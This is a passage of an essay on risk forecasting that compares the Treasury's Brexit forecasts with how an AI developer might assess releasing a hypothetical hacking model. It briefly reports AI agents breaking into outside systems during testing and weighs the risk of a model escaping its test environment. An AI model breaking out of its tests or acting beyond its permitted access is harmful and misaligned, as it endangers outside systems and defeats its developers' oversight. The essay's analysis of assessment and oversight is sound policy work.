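The recession didn't come. Full Fact's *Has there been a recession since the EU referendum?* (2017) found that GDP had grown in every quarter since the vote and that unemployment had fallen from 4.9% to 4.3%, the lowest rate since 1975. The Treasury was right about the pound, which fell by 13% in the first year.

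The scenarios compared leaving with remaining, so growth alone doesn't refute them, but a rough check is possible for the first year. City AM's *Brexit could cut sterling by 15 per cent and cost 800k jobs* lists the quarterly growth rates in the official Budget forecast and in the Treasury's scenarios. The economy would have grown by about 2.2% under the Budget forecast and shrunk by 0.4% in the shock scenario, the milder of the Treasury's two, a difference of 2.6 points. It grew by 1.7%, so the shortfall was 0.5 points, about a fifth of what the shock scenario implied. The Budget forecast is an imperfect counterfactual, but it would have to be very wrong to explain so large a gap between the implied and actual shortfalls.

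Some evidence suggests that the government's stake in the result mattered. The National Audit Office's *HM Treasury’s economic analysis in the lead‑up to the referendum* (2017) compared the Treasury's analysis with three other short-term studies and found that the Treasury's estimates were the largest, although the Treasury claimed that its findings were within the range of published estimates. The chancellor, George Osborne, called the analysis "economic facts" in his foreword, and the summary didn't mention the uncertainty prominently. The Treasury later told the auditors that it had not been making a forecast, which is hard to reconcile with a headline announcing that Britain would enter recession.

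Like the Treasury, all the other short-term studies of a vote for Brexit predicted a loss. Forecasters with no campaign to win made a similar mistake about timing even after the vote. Full Fact's *How accurate have Brexit forecasts been since the referendum?* cites research showing that they expected growth to fall sharply in 2017 and then rebound, but it slowed more gradually. Cambridge Judge Business School blames the Treasury's error on an arbitrary assumption that the result would raise uncertainty almost to its peak in the recession of the early 1990s. An economist with no stake could have made the same assumption, but a department that wanted people to vote Remain had less reason to question it.

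The Treasury's long-term estimates, published that April, have held up better. They put GDP 6.2% lower after 15 years if Britain left with a negotiated trade agreement. *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (Bloom, Bunn and colleagues, 2025) estimates that leaving had reduced GDP by 6% to 8% by the end of 2025. Jessop's *What the NBER gets wrong on the ‘Economic Impact of Brexit’* rejects that estimate as almost entirely wrong, and Wilkes's *Brexit at 10* puts the official figure at about 4%. John Springford's *How Brexit has made Britain poorer* (Centre for European Reform, 2026) describes the damage as gradual.

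In its long-term analysis, the Treasury chose assumptions that critics at the Centre for Economic Performance considered too cautious. It therefore overstated the immediate damage and may have understated the eventual damage, although it had the same stake in both forecasts, so readers can't correct for a conflict of interest by adjusting every figure in the same direction.

Outside review didn't solve the problem either, because a reviewer can check the calculations but has little control over how a minister presents them. Charles Bean, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, reviewed the short-term analysis and said it provided reasonable estimates. Politis' *Ten Years On, Brexit Has Left Britain Poorer and More Divided* reports his later view that Osborne had overstated the short-term danger.

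### When the developer is the assessor

An AI developer has a more direct stake than the Treasury, because it earns money from the models it releases. It might understate a risk in order to release sooner, or exaggerate a model's power to impress investors. Neither requires an obviously dishonest number. In the chain that produced $200 million of harm to hospitals, each of the four inputs was uncertain by a factor of 3. If the developer makes each one just 20% lower, the total falls to $82 million:

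200 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 82

Governments have tried to solve this problem by using independent forecasters. The economist Jeffrey Frankel found in 2011 that official budget forecasts in 33 countries were too optimistic on average, especially for years further ahead. In Chile, the finance ministry prepares the budget, but independent panels estimate the long-run copper price and the economy's potential growth. AI companies could divide the work similarly. The developer would test the hacking model, while a panel, which wouldn't need access to the weights, would estimate how quickly hospitals patch and when an equivalent open model will arrive.

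Independence removes a motive for bias but doesn't make forecasts accurate. In March 2024, the independent Office for Budget Responsibility underestimated borrowing for the following financial year by £65 billion. Outside assessors of AI models also depend on developers for evidence. METR did, and Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. As long as developers choose both the assumptions and the evidence, their total estimates deserve little trust. The inputs are more useful, because readers can at least compare them with other sources.

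### Forecasts that change what happens

After the referendum, the Bank of England cut its interest rate from 0.5% to 0.25% and expanded its purchases of government bonds by £60 billion. It also announced up to £10 billion of corporate bond purchases and a scheme that could support £100 billion of lending. The Treasury had assumed no response from the Bank, to avoid prejudging its policy. The Treasury had also assumed that the government would immediately start the formal process of leaving the EU, but it waited until March 2017.

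The National Audit Office lists these responses as context for the Treasury's errors. They only partly excuse the errors, because the Bank acted in August 2016, when the economy was already growing, and changes in interest rates usually take a year or more to have their full effect. Still, people do respond to forecasts, and their responses can make the forecasts wrong.

Suppose that hospitals would suffer 90 break-ins next year without any warning, and that each break-in in a published forecast leads them to take precautions that prevent half a break-in:

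actual break-ins = 90 − ½ × published forecast

If the developer publishes a forecast of 90, only 45 happen. If it publishes 45, hospitals take fewer precautions and 67 or 68 happen. Only a forecast of 60 comes true. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a correct public forecast can exist even when people react to it, if their reactions change smoothly with the forecast and the outcome has limits.

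Political decisions often respond less smoothly to forecasts. Suppose a regulator will ban general release if the forecast is above 50 break-ins, and a ban would reduce break-ins to 10. If we ignore the hospitals' own precautions, any forecast up to 50 leads to 90 break-ins and any higher forecast leads to 10, so no single published number can be right. But two conditional forecasts, of 90 break-ins without a ban and 10 with one, can both be correct.

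Central banks have a similar difficulty. Taylor describes how the Bank of England based its inflation forecast on the interest rates that markets expected. When the forecast was above or below the 2% target, readers concluded that rates would have to differ from that path, and then had to work out how this would affect inflation. He suggests that the Bank could use a rate path from its own models, as Sweden's central bank does. That would make the forecast easier to interpret, though markets would still react to it.

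A published assessment showing that the hacking model would be very valuable may also lead a rival to hurry to release its own model. The developer can account for this by writing one forecast in which the rival launches early and another in which it doesn't. It would still have to estimate how much publishing the assessment changes the chance of an early launch.

These reactions also make forecasts harder to grade afterwards. If the developer warns of a wave of attacks and hospitals patch in time, the warning looks like a false alarm. Similarly, few computer systems failed at the start of 2000, which could mean that the repairs made beforehand worked or that the danger had been small. Some countries that spent much less on repairs also had few problems, which suggests that part of the spending was unnecessary. But those countries also benefited from software that others had fixed. An assessor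 of the hacking model could likewise compare hospitals that acted on the warning with hospitals that didn't.

Publishing a forecast can occasionally cause the harm it describes. A report that a bank is about to fail can start a run on it, and a detailed adverse case could give attackers ideas. That is a good reason to send the details to a regulator and publish a shorter version. Otherwise, the problem mostly affects forecasts that treat other people's decisions as fixed, whereas people deciding on a release mainly need conditional forecasts.

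### The record of AI forecasts

In one survey, the median expert predicted that the best score on a hard coding benchmark in 2026 would be 14%. A model has since scored 33%, though on a different set of problems from the one in the forecast. The experts may well have underestimated progress, but if the new problems are easier, the gap between the two scores overstates their error. Running the model on the original problems would settle this.

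Earlier forecasts had clearer targets. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI progress. They expected the best model to solve about 13% of a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, but it solved 50%. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts in the field put it at 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. One unlikely event doesn't prove that a probability was wrong, but several surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence that forecasters underestimated AI progress.

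Forecasters have also overestimated AI. In Steinhardt's exercise, progress was slower than expected on a test of whether models could resist deliberately misleading images. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists, partly because the job involves more than reading scans. The biological-risk forecasters underestimated AI's test scores but overestimated how much it would help novices.

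An assessor therefore shouldn't simply multiply the estimated harm by the ratio of 33% to 14%. Faster progress also reaches rivals. The developer's central forecast was 1 unit of harm a month for four months, until an equivalent open model arrives. Suppose that progress is faster than expected, so that the hacking model causes 2 units a month but the open model arrives after two months. The marginal harm is the same:

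1 × 4 = 2 × 2 = 4

If the open model does as much damage once it arrives, hospitals suffer 24 units over the year instead of 12. Underestimating AI may therefore matter more to a regulator planning for the whole industry than to a developer deciding on one release.

Forecasters can use their record to correct their ranges. If they give 95th percentiles for ten test scores and four of the scores turn out higher, the ranges are almost certainly too low or too narrow, because only about one score in twenty should exceed its 95th percentile. The correction will be rough because capability measurements are weak. British officials have already revised their slowest AI scenario to assume more progress.

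Developers can also rely less on predicted dates by tying safeguards to a trigger, such as a model breaking into practice networks a set number of times. The trigger works even if a capable model arrives two years early, but a developer whose safeguards take two years to build still needs some forecast of when they will be needed.

### Harm before anyone decides on a release

In July 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems during testing, before any release. Even a perfect assessment of the release decision would have come too late to prevent this.

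An assessor can miss such harm even if the arithmetic is correct. Suppose testing the hacking model carries a 2% chance of an escape that would cost $5 billion, an expected loss of $100 million. By the time the developer chooses between holding back, limited release and general release, the tests are over. The loss is the same under all three options, so it cancels out when the assessor compares them.

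The risk that a model escapes during testing matters for an earlier decision about how to run the tests. If an escape would cause $5 billion of harm, and better isolation costs $20 million and reduces the chance of an escape from 2% to 0.5%, the isolation prevents $75 million of expected harm and is clearly worth buying. Isolation may also make the tests less realistic, so the developer has to weigh the lower risk of an escape against the risk of learning less about the model.

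Environmental assessors have had similar trouble setting the boundaries of an assessment. A road builder could split a long highway into short sections, each with modest effects, and never assess the whole. American courts have limited this practice, and a European directive of 2001 requires authorities to assess many plans and programmes before they approve individual projects. An AI developer could likewise assess a model before training starts, before tests that use outside tools, before its own staff get access and before release. Most of these assessments could be short, such as one for a test on an isolated computer.

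This would deal with much of the problem, but only if somebody has the authority to stop a training run or a test, which a committee that meets only to approve releases does not have. Some harm would also remain outside any one company's assessment, such as the combined effect of many developers' models on the number of attacks on hospitals.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Assessing a model earlier also means having less evidence. David Collingridge described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time they know the effects, the technology is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive.

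Leaded petrol, for example, went on sale in the 1920s. Some doctors warned about lead from the start, but nobody could measure how much harm exhaust fumes would do to whole populations. Better evidence came decades later, after engines, refineries and fuel supplies had adapted to lead. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped only in 2021.

The developer faces the same dilemma in choosing how long to test the hacking model with a limited release. The figures come from varying the length of the earlier trial, in which the severe scenario has a 10% chance and four accounts leak over the year. They ignore false alarms and assume that the developer notices every leak.

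| Length of trial | Chance of seeing no leak in the severe scenario | Expected value over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 71% | $2.5 billion |
| 3 months | 32% | $4.3 billion |
| 5 months | 12% | $4.8 billion |
| 9 months | 0.4% | $4.1 billion |

A developer running a one-month trial would usually miss the danger, so the trial is worth less than keeping the release limited all year, which is worth $3.25 billion. After nine months, the developer would know almost everything it needed to, but would have little of the year left to benefit from general release. Five months is about the best compromise. With different figures, the best length could be two months or ten, but the trade-off would remain.

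Collingridge thought that people should expect to make mistakes and choose technologies that let them discover and correct them easily. For the hacking model, this favours hosted access over downloadable weights, and good monitoring over a longer forecast. The advice is sensible, but it works only if the first mistake is survivable.

### What decision-makers would use instead

The Office for Budget Responsibility concluded from its pandemic scenarios that such scenarios are useful even when uncertainty is very high. It has an interest in saying so, but the borrowing figures support the claim. In the central scenario, borrowing rose to 16.4% of GDP in 2020–21 and fell to 7.0% the next year. Actual borrowing in both years was between the central and upside scenarios. A minister who used them would have known roughly how much the government needed to borrow during the emergency, but would have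 had a very poor idea of prices four years later.

Anyone who rejects assessments for frontier AI has to name an alternative. Relying on the chief executive's judgement could lead to the same problems. A chief executive can also make the same wrong assumption in every scenario, has a larger stake in the decision than most assessors, and may underestimate AI as badly as the experts did. The main difference is that nobody else can inspect the chief executive's assumptions.

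A developer could copy its rivals instead of assessing its own model. This saves effort but relies on their assessments, which have the same faults and concern different models.

A simple rule, such as never releasing a model that can break into a well-defended network, has more to recommend it because it leaves a developer less room to adjust the numbers. But somebody has to choose the capability level at which the rule applies, and that choice depends on a forecast of how much harm a model at that level would cause. The rule would also have kept GPT-6 Astra from defenders as well as attackers, and assessments are meant to answer questions such as whether that would have been better.

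The developer could also have insurers or courts put a price on the risk. An insurer has a reason to be careful because it loses money if its estimate is too low. But it still has to make that estimate, and no insurer could pay for the worst outcomes. Courts can wait for evidence, but that means a hospital hit by an attack gets compensation only afterward.

All of these alternatives require forecasting, although a simple rule needs fewer forecasts than a full assessment. The sceptic's case is strongest when a developer justifies an irreversible release with a single total. It is much weaker when an assessment leads the developer to isolate a test or watch for leaked accounts, because those measures help under a wide range of assumptions.

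A developer could check whether its assessments are worth the effort. Before reading an assessment, the people responsible for the release would write down which option they would choose and what they expect to happen. After reading it, they would record any changes to either, and a year later they would compare both sets of expectations with the results. If the assessments never changed a decision or improved a forecast, the company could reasonably stop paying for them. British law requires the Office for Budget Responsibility to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year, which is how we know the £216 billion and £180 billion figures.
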